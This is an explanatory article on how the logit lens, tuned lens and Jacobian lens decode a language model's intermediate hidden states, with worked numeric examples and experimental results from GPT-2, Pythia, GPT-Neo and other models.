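# Reading the intermediate layers of language models: the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

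## What a hidden state is and how a lens turns it into words

A language model such as GPT-2 or Claude predicts the next word of a text by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of layers, often several dozen. People can read the model's input and output but not the numbers in between. A *lens* is a fixed mathematical map that turns the numbers from partway through the stack into a ranked list of words. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, use lenses to see at what depth a prediction forms and, more ambitiously, to find steps of reasoning that never appear in the output.

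There are three main lenses. The logit lens, from 2020, applies the model's own output layer, unchanged, to an earlier layer. The tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues describe in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), adds a map before the output layer, trained to bring the word list as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The newest is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They built it by measuring how small changes partway through the layers affect what the model goes on to write. The three lenses can give quite different words for the same hidden state.

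A short prompt makes the difference concrete: "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". It serves as a test item in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The answer is "red". To reach it by reasoning, a model has to work out that the fourth planet is Mars and then recall what color Mars is. "Mars" is an *intermediate concept*: it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a word list with "Mars" at the top is neither an echo of the input nor a forecast of the next word. (A model might also have learned to jump from the phrase straight to "red". Nobody can tell from the answer alone.)

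### From a token to a prediction

The models in this report are decoder-only transformers, which predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. The model first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, has more than 250,000. Suppose each of the ten words in the Mars prompt is one token. An embedding table maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers whose length, d, is usually several thousand.

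From then on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, the *residual stream*. A layer does not overwrite this vector. It computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

h′ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention block, Attn, moves information between positions. At the last position of the Mars prompt, "is", it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then adds in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. Without attention, no information about "planet", "fourth" or "Sun" could reach the last position, where the model has to produce the answer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and shrinks the result back to length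 d. Barez and colleagues connect MLP blocks with the recall of facts, so the step from "fourth planet" to "Mars" could well happen there.

Each block only adds to the vector, so the vector after layer ℓ equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks up to ℓ have added. The vector at one layer and one position is called a *hidden state*. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, uses the open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, for its examples. A ten-token input to this model produces 340 hidden states, and a researcher can apply a lens to any of them.

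After the last layer, three operations turn the final hidden state into a prediction. The first is normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size. One common version divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, which keeps the vector's direction, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean first, and most models multiply each entry by a learned factor afterwards. The second operation is the *unembedding*, a matrix W_U with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the normalized state gives that token's *logit*, a single number. The third is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total to give probabilities. In a three-word vocabulary, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "red", "brown" and "blue" give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24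 and 0.09.

These three operations can be applied to any list of d numbers, wherever it came from, including a hidden state from layer 12. All three lenses rely on this.

### One formula, three lenses

Every lens discussed here has the form

reading = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

where h is the hidden state at the layer under study, the *source layer*. A is a matrix with d rows and d columns, and b is a vector of length d. Both are fixed for a given layer and stay the same for every prompt. The *reading* is the resulting list of tokens, ranked by score. The part inside the brackets, A h + b, is an *affine map*: a multiplication followed by the addition of a constant. With single numbers instead of vectors, turning x into 3x + 2 is an affine map.

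Feeding h directly into the unembedding can produce the wrong word because, according to the documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software, representations may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. The same concept can lie along one direction at layer 10 and another at the end, which researchers call *representational drift*. For example, an invented model has two-number hidden states and two tokens. Its unembedding has the row (2, 0) for "Mars" and the row (0, 2) for "red", so at the output the first number stands for Mars and the second for red. If layer 10 instead represents Mars with the second number, and the hidden state there is (0, 1), the unembedding wrongly favors "red", with a logit of 2 against 0 for "Mars". A matrix A that swaps the two numbers turns the state into (1, 0), and the logits become 2 for "Mars" and 0 for "red".

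The bias b can do harm as well as good. If b is (0, 3), the sum A h + b comes to (1, 3), the logits are 2 and 6, and "red" is back on top although the hidden state has not changed. A bias adds the same amount whatever the prompt. (Normalization is left out of this example. Dividing by the root mean square would shrink or stretch both logits together and leave their order alone.)

The three designs differ in how they fill in A and b.

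| Lens | A | b | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity matrix (leaves h as it is) | zero | no fitting |
| Tuned lens | learned matrix | learned vector | training to match the model's final output |
| Jacobian lens | average derivative of later hidden states with respect to h | zero | averaging over a body of text |

In the first row, A h + b is just h, which amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. The other two rows are each based on a piece of mathematics.

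Training a tuned lens adjusts A and b to make the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the model's distribution and the lens's as small as possible, averaged over a large amount of text. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each token's probability under the first distribution is multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the second distribution's, and the results are added up. If the model gives "red" 0.8 and "blue" 0.2 while a lens gives them 0.5 each, the divergence of the lens from the model is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.32 bits instead. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal.

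The Jacobian lens uses derivatives. A derivative is the change in an output per small change in an input. A function with several inputs and outputs has one derivative for each input-output pair, and the *Jacobian* is the matrix of these derivatives. For example, the function that turns (x, y) into (xy, x + 3y) has a Jacobian with rows (5, 2) and (1, 3) at the point (2, 5), so raising x by 0.01 there raises the first output by 0.05. At (2, 1) the first row is (1, 2) instead. The Jacobian of a nonlinear function depends on the point where it is calculated, so a language model's Jacobian depends on the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over many prompts and positions. In the example, averaging the Jacobians at the two points gives the rows (3, 2) and (1, 3).

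Multiplying a function's Jacobian by its input can give a different result from the function itself. At (2, 5), the function above has the value (10, 17), but its Jacobian multiplied by (2, 5) gives (20, 17). The purely additive output is correct, but the output that involves a product is doubled. The Jacobian lens therefore weights each direction in h by the average effect that small changes along it have on later output, and does not try to reconstruct the final hidden state.

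Multiplying W_U by A gives a matrix with one row per token. Each row is a direction at the source layer, called that token's *lens vector*. In the invented model, the lens vector for "Mars" under the swapping matrix is (0, 2), which points the same way as the hidden state (0, 1). Under the logit lens, the lens vectors are the rows of W_U.

Published formulas vary a little. Barez and colleagues, for instance, omit normalization from their formulas for the logit lens and the tuned lens. This doesn't change the ranking of tokens if normalization only rescales the vector, but it can if normalization also subtracts a mean or applies learned factors.

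### What a fitted lens leaves to its maker

The formula leaves four decisions unstated. One is the *target layer*, the later layer that the lens is fitted to reproduce or measure effects on. This is usually the last layer, though Gurnee and colleagues' default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 targets the second-to-last.

The two lenses also differ in their target positions. A tuned lens on the word "is" learns to match only the model's prediction at "is". The Jacobian lens includes effects on that position and every later one. Suppose the model would continue "red, because Mars has iron-rich dust". A direction in the hidden state that makes "Mars" more likely a few tokens later contributes to the Jacobian, but it helps the tuned lens only to the extent that it also helps predict "red".

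The two fitted lenses also differ in that the tuned lens minimizes a loss, while the Jacobian lens uses a derivative. Minimizing a loss picks up anything in h that correlates with the output, even if the later layers don't use it, whereas a derivative picks up only what the later layers respond to. Gurnee and colleagues call the first approach correlational and the second causal, and most of the dispute over the two lenses stems from this difference.

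The last decision is which corpus, or body of text, will supply the hidden states. A tuned lens trained with the settings that Belrose and colleagues report uses some 65 million tokens (250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each), while the default Jacobian lens uses 128,000. Building a logit lens requires no text and no decisions, but its formula still assumes that h is already in the coordinates of the target layer, which is the final layer.

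### Lenses and probes

Before there were lenses, researchers mostly read hidden states with *probes*. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on hidden states that people have labelled, for example as coming from a noun or a verb. A probe for the Mars prompt would need a collection of prompts about different planets, with a label for each. *Lenses*, a set of teaching notes by Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), points out that probes also need to be trained again for every layer. The trained probe could only choose between Mars, Venus and Jupiter, so it would return a planet even if the hidden state had more to do with rust. The *R-lens* post uses probes of this kind alongside its lenses, with ten options in each category (ten famous athletes, for example), to estimate the earliest layer at which the right concept could be read.

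A lens needs no human labels, and it can answer with any token in the model's vocabulary. Lenses and probes overlap, though. Belrose and colleagues call the tuned lens a probe, since it is also a trained map from hidden states to an answer. But the tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output distribution, which removes the incentive to learn more than the model has learned. A probe trained on human labels can learn things that the model never computed. For example, given a hidden state that holds only the concepts "fourth", "planet" and "Sun", a strong enough classifier could learn to combine them and report Mars by itself.

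A tuned lens also keeps the model's unembedding instead of learning a new one, which makes the lens much smaller. If d is 4,000 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the matrix A has 16 million entries, while a new unembedding would have 200 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding took considerably more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

Probes still have one clear advantage over lenses, which can only return single tokens. Many concepts don't have their own token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens, so "photo" in a lens reading could belong to that word or to many others. A probe can target any property for which someone can collect labeled examples, including properties that have no name in the vocabulary. But a probe that finds Mars in a hidden state shows only that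 the information can be extracted. As *J-Space* notes, this does not mean that the model uses it, and even with the Jacobian lens, which starts from average effects, the only way to test whether the model uses the information on a particular prompt is to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

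## Reading with the model's own output layer: the logit lens

The logit lens is the simplest way to read a hidden state. It requires no training and skips the model's remaining layers, so it decodes the state from layer 20, for example, as though layer 20 were the last layer.

The best argument for the logit lens is that it needs no training. A fitted lens can pick up associations from the text it was fitted on that the hidden state doesn't contain. For example, if "fourth planet" often comes shortly before "red" in that text, the fitted matrix could turn traces of "fourth" and "planet" into "red". The lens would then show "red" at layers where the model has not yet computed anything about color. The logit lens can't add such associations because it uses only the hidden state and the model's own unembedding. If it ranks "Mars" first, the hidden state has a larger dot product with the "Mars"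 row of the unembedding than with any other row. The match could still be a coincidence, since some token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has to rank first even when the hidden state can't be meaningfully read through the unembedding.

The lens also has an exact interpretation. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so

h_final = h_ℓ + (all updates from the layers after ℓ)

Belrose and colleagues describe the logit lens as setting the part in brackets to zero. Ignoring normalization, a token's final logit is the logit from the lens plus the later layers' contribution. If "red" has a final logit of 12 and the lens gives it 3 at layer 20, the later layers contribute the other 9. The lens therefore gives a running total, and only experiments can show whether that total is also a sensible guess at the next word.

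### GPT-2, layer by layer

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist named the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. (A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older Google model, had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier.) In the post, nostalgebraist examines the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers, as it processes the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

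For two stretches of ten tokens, nostalgebraist drew a grid with a column for each token and a row for every second layer, and printed the lens's top token in each cell. Another set of plots showed the rank of the model's final top token at each layer. A third showed the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one.

The readings changed fairly regularly with depth. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech and register, and the guesses then improved, though some tokens skipped a stage. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and only later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" at some layers, but the model's final prediction was a comma, whereas the abstract has "billion". In most cases, the middle layers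 had already greatly narrowed the candidates, but the leading ones were not yet in their final order.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) recorded the layer at which the model's eventual top token reached first place and stayed there, using 10,000 examples of Wikipedia text and a 24-layer GPT-2. Only about 12 percent of the predictions settled in the first twelve layers. About 58 percent settled in the last three, including 34 percent in the very last. So GPT-2 often ranks good candidates highly by the middle layers, but its final top token usually settles into first place late.

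The early layers puzzled nostalgebraist. After a single layer, the distribution was already closer to the model's final output than to the input, and from there it moved smoothly toward the output. GPT-2 uses one matrix as both its embedding table and its unembedding, so applying the lens to the raw embedding of "plasma" gives back "plasma" with a probability close to 1. Since layers only add to this vector, one would have expected the early readings to resemble the input and a gradual shift toward the output somewhere in the middle.

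Copying would be hard to explain if the model discarded its input after one layer. One prompt mentions that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, then starts a parallel sentence and stops just before the word would appear again. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the readings only in the last few layers.

Some of the puzzle came from the choice of plot. KL divergence isn't a distance, and the divergences between successive layers don't sum to the divergence between the first and last. At the suggestion of two readers, nostalgebraist measured every layer against the input instead. The jump after the first layer remained but was much smaller. Input tokens often fell only to a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is still high in a vocabulary of 50,000, and the first "plasma" was preserved unusually well. As a possible explanation, nostalgebraist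 suggested that early layers might preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later ones can copy them, but then "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract should also have been preserved, and they weren't.

A commenter had a simpler explanation for the jump. An embedding reflects only one word, so it is bound to predict the next word poorly. The first layer is the first to add context, so it should improve the prediction more than any other layer. An experiment by Belrose and colleagues on Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, fits this explanation. They removed one layer at a time and measured how well the model still predicted text. Removing the first layer made the predictions much worse, while removing any other layer made almost no difference.

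### Why it works at all

One could easily build a model that makes exactly the same predictions as GPT-2 but that the logit lens cannot read at all. Each layer would begin by rotating the hidden state in an arbitrary way, and would undo the previous layer's rotation in its own calculations. No information would be lost, but the unembedding matches only the last layer's coordinates, so it would turn every earlier state into gibberish.

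nostalgebraist gives two reasons why training doesn't produce such a model. One is the residual connection. A layer computes x + f(x), so leaving the coordinates alone takes no effort (f just has to be zero), while rotating them takes a large and precise f. The other is weight decay, a standard part of training that penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If one layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1. If ten layers each make a change of size 0.1, the penalty is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. Weight decay therefore favors many small steps in the same direction over one big step.

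There is some direct evidence that layers refine a running prediction in small steps. Belrose and colleagues looked at the loss from decoding a hidden state directly, and at the gradient of that loss with respect to the state. The gradient is the direction in which moving the state would increase the loss fastest, so if layers refine the prediction, their updates should point away from it. At every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95 percent of the time. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size, but the vectors have more than eight million entries (all positions in a sequence taken together), and for random vectors of that length only 5 percent of cosines would fall below about −0.0006.

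Both reasons make a change of coordinates less likely, but the coordinates may still change if the change has an offsetting benefit. We can't predict from this argument how much drift to expect in a particular model.

### Single updates and weights

If the unembedding can read the whole stream, it may also be able to read the pieces that layers add to it. The output of an MLP block is a sum

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_n v_n

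where the vectors v are fixed weights of the model and the coefficients m depend on the input. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 such vectors in each of its 12 layers. Multiplying one of them by the unembedding gives a ranked list of tokens, and there is no need to run the model.

Geva and colleagues sampled 120 of these vectors and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns among the top 30 tokens of each. One list included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". A pattern had to cover at least four tokens, and 36.7 percent of the tokens belonged to one. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, the figure was 16 percent, which shows that people readily find patterns even in lists produced from random vectors.

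Adding such a vector v to the stream with coefficient m raises a token's logit by the dot product of m·v with the token's row in the unembedding. This multiplies the token's probability by e raised to that dot product, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A dot product of 0.7 roughly doubles it. Geva and colleagues used this to change the model's behavior. They picked ten vectors with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3, a high value. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, though the model's predictions became somewhat worse in general. Belrose and colleagues instead switched off the vectors with the most toxic top tokens. This lowered toxicity from 50 to 43 percent in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, but by no more than 2 points in four other models, including a GPT-2.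 The edits are too different for the second result to refute the first, but it does suggest that a toxic-looking word list is weak evidence about what a vector does.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to all the model's weights, including those of attention. An attention head has a matrix that determines what it writes into the stream when it attends to a given token. Projecting both sides of this matrix into the vocabulary gives a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, and a large entry means attending to one token promotes the other. In GPT-2 medium, the largest entries for some heads grouped around gender, geography or word parts. Dar and colleagues chose these heads by hand from 384, so the examples show only that such heads exist.

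Their comparison of two BERT models is stronger evidence. The models had the same training data and vocabulary but started from different random weights, so their internal directions are unrelated. When the weights were projected into the vocabulary, each layer's weights in one model correlated best with those of the same-numbered layer in the other. Without the projection, the matching looked random. This would be hard to explain unless the vocabulary provides coordinates that both models use.

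It is less clear how far this extends. Belrose and colleagues automatically scored each token list by how similar its tokens are to each other. For one set of directions derived from attention weights in Pythia 125M, most lists scored no better than lists from shuffled weights, but a minority scored far better. The method did poorly in preliminary tests on larger models.

### Normalization, and how much to read at once

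People compute the logit lens differently, first in how they handle the final normalization. Belrose and colleagues apply all of it, while nostalgebraist rescaled the states but left out the learned factors that follow. Dar and colleagues normalize hidden states but not weights, because normalized hidden states give readings that are easier to interpret.

Rescaling the hidden state preserves the ranking of tokens but changes their probabilities. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 0.67. Tripling the length of the hidden state changes the logits to 6, 3 and 0 and raises that probability to 0.95, although the state contains no new information. Comparing layers by KL divergence therefore requires normalization; otherwise, differences in length will look like differences in confidence. Fuller forms of normalization also reorder the tokens. When Geva and colleagues compared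 the top-30 token lists for GPT-2's MLP vectors with and without normalization, the lists overlapped by 64.5 percent on average (tokens on both lists as a share of tokens on either), or roughly 23 or 24 shared tokens. So normalization usually preserves the broad concept but may change particular words in a list.

It also matters whether one reads the whole stream or a single block's update. Say that "planet" has a logit of 8 in the stream and "Mars" has 1, and that the next MLP block adds 5 to "Mars". The stream still puts "planet" first, by 8 to 6. The update alone puts "Mars" first, and so shows what that block contributed. (The sums work only without normalization, because normalizing two vectors and then adding them is not the same as adding them first.)

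In practice, whole MLP updates are hard to read. In the annotation study by Geva and colleagues, only 11.8 percent of the top tokens of complete updates belonged to a concept, a smaller share than for random vectors. Counting punctuation and common function words as concepts raised this to 46 percent. An update mixes thousands of vectors, and a few that promote very common words can outweigh the rest. Projecting any unit, whether a whole update or a single vector, also shows only its direct effect on the output. If a later layer uses "Mars" from the stream to look up a color, the list of top tokens doesn't show that effect.

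### Where the readings break down

Most of these results come from GPT-2, on which the lens works better than on some other models. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it failed on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Running the hidden state through the model's last layer before decoding helped only partly. Even with this change, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

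The logit lens fails in a different way on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, its top token is often the *input* token. nostalgebraist had expected to see roughly this in GPT-2 but didn't. The input's immediate disappearance in GPT-2, which may be an effect of the lens, is therefore not a general property of transformers. This difference also makes readings hard to compare between models, because at the same relative depth the top tokens may be guesses about the next token in one model and repeat the current token in another.

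The logit lens can also be biased, giving some tokens too much probability on every kind of text, even where its readings look reasonable. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model, and taking the KL divergence between the two averages. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 or 5 bits. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens, on average, 1/16 of the probability that the model gives them, and 5 bits means 1/32. This average is logarithmic and weighted toward the tokens that the model predicts most. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by only 0.0068 bits, or about half a percent.

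Belrose and colleagues conclude that one can't treat successive readings as a belief that the model updates. A rational agent doesn't change its mind in a direction an observer could have predicted. If the lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, an observer can predict that later layers will raise it, whatever the text. Suppose the later layers add 5 to the logit of "the" on every prompt. The lens sets their updates to zero, so every earlier reading is 5 too low. Zero is an arbitrary substitute for updates whose average isn't zero, and a learned constant would be better.

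A constant can't correct for representational drift, though. To measure drift, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how much each entry of the hidden state varies across a text, and which entries vary together. If a model's hidden states had only two entries, uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1 at one layer and 1 and 4 at another, the similarity of the two matrices would be (4×1 + 1×4)/17, or 0.47. Identical matrices would score 1.

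In Pythia 12B, two entries of the hidden state start to vary enormously at layer 4 and dominate the others. With those two removed, the similarity between layers declines smoothly as they get farther apart. The final layer often differs sharply even from the layers just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it treats every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates.

Covariance measures drift only indirectly, however. The matrices would stay the same if two directions with equal variance swapped meanings, and they would change if a feature grew in magnitude without changing direction. Still, together with the failures on GPT-Neo, the results are good evidence that the layers share coordinates only approximately. To correct for this, Belrose and colleagues propose learning a matrix and a constant for every layer, which gives up the logit lens's advantage of needing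 no training.

Defenders of the logit lens can reply that it needs the coordinates to match only in the layers being read, and that in later layers they mostly do, because fewer updates remain for the lens to ignore and there is less chance for drift. The most recent support comes from Gurnee and colleagues, even though they built a competing lens. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a prompt that required the model to get from Mars to red, the logit lens showed first "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. Below about 58 percent of the model's depth, it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". On two harder inputs, a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, it gave mostly noise at every depth before the final layers. They chose their prompts to illustrate such failures, so these cases don't show how often the lens fails. Overall, they judge that the logit lens captures much of the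 structure that the Jacobian lens finds, though less reliably in early layers, and that it is very useful in practice.

Finding a relevant word with the logit lens is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one. If "Mars" appears in the upper layers for a prompt that never mentions it, fitting can't have produced it, because the lens has no fitted parameters, and exactly the right word is unlikely to appear by chance. If layer 10 gives gibberish, the model may not have computed "Mars" yet, or it may represent it in coordinates that the unembedding can't read. The logit lens can't distinguish these two cases.

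## Fitting each layer to the model's final prediction: the tuned lens

Supporters of the tuned lens think that when the logit lens gives gibberish, the model has often already computed something useful, but in different coordinates from those the unembedding uses. In their view, every layer holds a *latent prediction*, a provisional guess about the next token that each layer's update improves a little. A small learned map should therefore be able to convert the guess into the unembedding's coordinates. Belrose and colleagues call this map a *translator*, and the series of readings from the first layer to the last a *prediction trajectory*.

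Experiments on *model stitching* provide some support for this view. Researchers connect the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another with an affine map, and the combined network works almost as well as the originals, even if the two were trained independently. If an affine map can connect two separate networks, it can plausibly connect two layers of the same one. The comparison is imperfect, because a stitched network still runs all its upper layers, whereas the tuned lens skips them.

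### The translator

Belrose and colleagues arrive at their formula by correcting the logit lens twice. The first correction adds a learned constant b to the hidden state, in place of the zero that the logit lens substitutes for all later updates. The second correction multiplies the state by a learned matrix A, which gives, for layer ℓ,

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

The translator is the pair A_ℓ and b_ℓ. The normalization and the unembedding remain the model's own.

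Besides correcting for drift, the matrix can scale down outliers, such as the two entries that vary enormously in Pythia 12B from layer 4 onward. Normalization divides by the size of the whole vector, so one huge entry shrinks all the others. The state (100, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of about 50, so normalization turns each of the last three entries into 0.02. If the matrix first scales the 100 down to 1, all four entries are 1 after normalization.

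For a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, A has 4,096² entries and b has 4,096, so each translator has about 16.8 million parameters. A set for 32 layers has about 537 million. By comparison, a single transformer layer of this width in the classic design has roughly 12 × 4,096², or 201 million, weights, a third of them in attention and the rest in the MLP. A lens at layer 10 of 32 therefore uses 16.8 million parameters in place of the roughly 4.4 billion weights in the 22 layers it skips.

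### Matching the model, not the text

Training looks for the A and b that minimize

average over text of KL(p_final ‖ p_lens)

where p_final is the model's final distribution at a position and p_lens is the lens's reading at the same position. One could instead train the lens to predict the token that actually comes next in the text. Belrose and colleagues avoid this because the lens, like a probe trained on human labels, could then learn things that the model hasn't. Suppose the model mistakenly completes the Mars prompt with "blue", while the text has "red". Training on the text would reward the lens for finding any trace in the hidden state that goes with "red", including traces the model ignores, and the lens could end up answering better than the model. Training on the model's output rewards it for "blue". *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a paper on sycophancy (the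 tendency of models to agree with their users), uses the same loss and gives the same reason.

The model's distribution is also a less noisy target than the actual next word. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "blue" 0.2, while the lens gives each 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the lens's probability minus the target's. With the model's distribution as the target, the gradient for "red" is always 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so training raises the logit. With the text as the target, the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 when the next word is "red" and 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 when it is "blue". If the next word is "red" 80 percent of the time, these gradients also average −0.3. So where the model's probabilities are accurate, both targets give the same average gradient, but the gradient varies much more with the text. The averages differ only where the model is wrong,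 and there the lens should follow the model.

### Training, step by step

The model's own weights stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues run the model on text to get the hidden state at every layer and the final distribution. Where they could, they used the validation set of the model's pretraining data. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation set, so for those they used the Pile's validation set (the Pile is a large public collection of text). They split the text into chunks of 2,048 tokens and kept a separate part for evaluation.

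Each layer gets its own translator, which starts as the identity, so the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens before training. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) write the translator as h + Wh + b and start W and b at zero, which also makes it the identity. They checked their code by confirming that the untrained version reproduced the logit lens.

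Each training step uses 2¹⁸ tokens, or 128 chunks. The optimizer is stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which moves the parameters against the gradient but carries over part of the earlier movement to smooth out noise between steps. If the gradient is longer than 1, the training code scales it down to length 1. The learning rate, which sets the size of each move, starts at 1.0 and falls linearly over the 250 steps. In the h + Wh + b form, a weight decay of 0.001 pulls W toward zero and the translator toward the identity. The translator therefore leaves directions that seldom affect the loss roughly unchanged, as the logit lens does.

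The 250 steps cover 32,000 chunks. Belrose and colleagues could train all the translators for a model in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors, and they released trained translators for widely used models.

They also had to decide whether to include the model's last layer in the lens, as nostalgebraist did in an attempted fix for GPT-Neo. They included it for GPT-Neo (with a lower starting learning rate of 0.25) and left it out for GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. On BLOOM they tried both, and the tuned lens made better predictions than the logit lens either way, so the translator does something that running the last layer does not.

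### How well it predicted in 2023

Belrose and colleagues measured prediction quality by *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a lens gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. If a lens gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, the geometric mean is about 0.136 and the perplexity is about 7.4, roughly the same as if the lens had chosen at random among seven or eight tokens, one of them correct.

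On 16.4 million tokens of held-out text per model, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the model families tested, with models as large as GPT-NeoX-20B (20 billion parameters). On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which share an architecture and training data, the tuned lens was better at every layer, and its results varied less from model to model. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave interpretable predictions well before layer 21, the first layer where the logit lens did.

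The tuned lens should improve on the logit lens at least somewhat, because its training starts from the logit lens and minimizes a quantity closely related to perplexity. The more informative result is that perplexity fell fairly smoothly with depth, as it should if each layer refines a running prediction. But this doesn't prove that the early layers hold a prediction, since perplexity would also fall if they only accumulated information useful for predicting the next token.

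*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) compared decoding the middle layers directly with decoding them through a learned affine map for each layer. Direct decoding had an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08. The learned maps raised it to between 0.30 and 0.36, so roughly two thirds of the readings were still wrong.

The tuned lens also had far less bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This, too, is largely a consequence of training. If a lens gives "the" too little probability on average, then changing b to raise it lowers the average loss, and training continues to do so until the gap has mostly closed. Low bias makes it easier to compare readings from different layers. (How much of the gain in the early layers comes from b alone is a separate question.)

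### Using a translator on another layer or model

If neighboring layers use nearly the same coordinates, a translator for one layer should also work on the next. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B by applying each translator to every other layer and measuring how much the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) rose. The increase was small overall, and smallest between nearby layers. It also tended to be smaller between layers with more similar covariance matrices, consistent with the earlier measurements of drift (the rank correlation between similarity and increase was −0.78).

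Moving a translator from a layer with the two outlier entries to one without them gave a larger penalty than moving one in the opposite direction. A possible reason is that the translator has learned to use the outliers, or at least to cancel them, and can't do so when they are missing.

Translators can also work on a fine-tuned version of the model they were made for. Belrose and colleagues took the translators for LLaMA 13B and used them, with a new unembedding, on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On a dataset of conversations, they did about as well as translators trained on Vicuna itself. On general web text, their KL divergence from the model's output was higher by at most 0.3 bits per byte. At a typical four bytes per token, that is 1.2 bits per token, which is not negligible. Still, the LLaMA translators did much better than the logit lens. Reusing translators could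 help track how a model changes during fine-tuning without training a new lens at each stage. However, the test covered only one pair of models, so it doesn't show how well this works after heavier training than Vicuna's.

### The same recipe in 2026

Researchers still use the 2023 recipe with few changes. Kapl and colleagues applied it to models with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. Some were ordinary transformers, while others had gained depth during training by duplicating layers, or ran the same block of layers more than once. The researchers kept the 2023 number of steps, tokens per step, loss, optimizer and weight decay, and changed only the starting learning rate, to 0.1. They trained each lens on text from its model's own pretraining data.

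Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, left all the settings unchanged. They trained lenses on text from the Pile for three models that take both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B. They then used the lenses on questions about images, such as "is there a blue sphere?" The probability of "yes" swung in the early and middle layers before it settled, and it swung more when the image was noisy.

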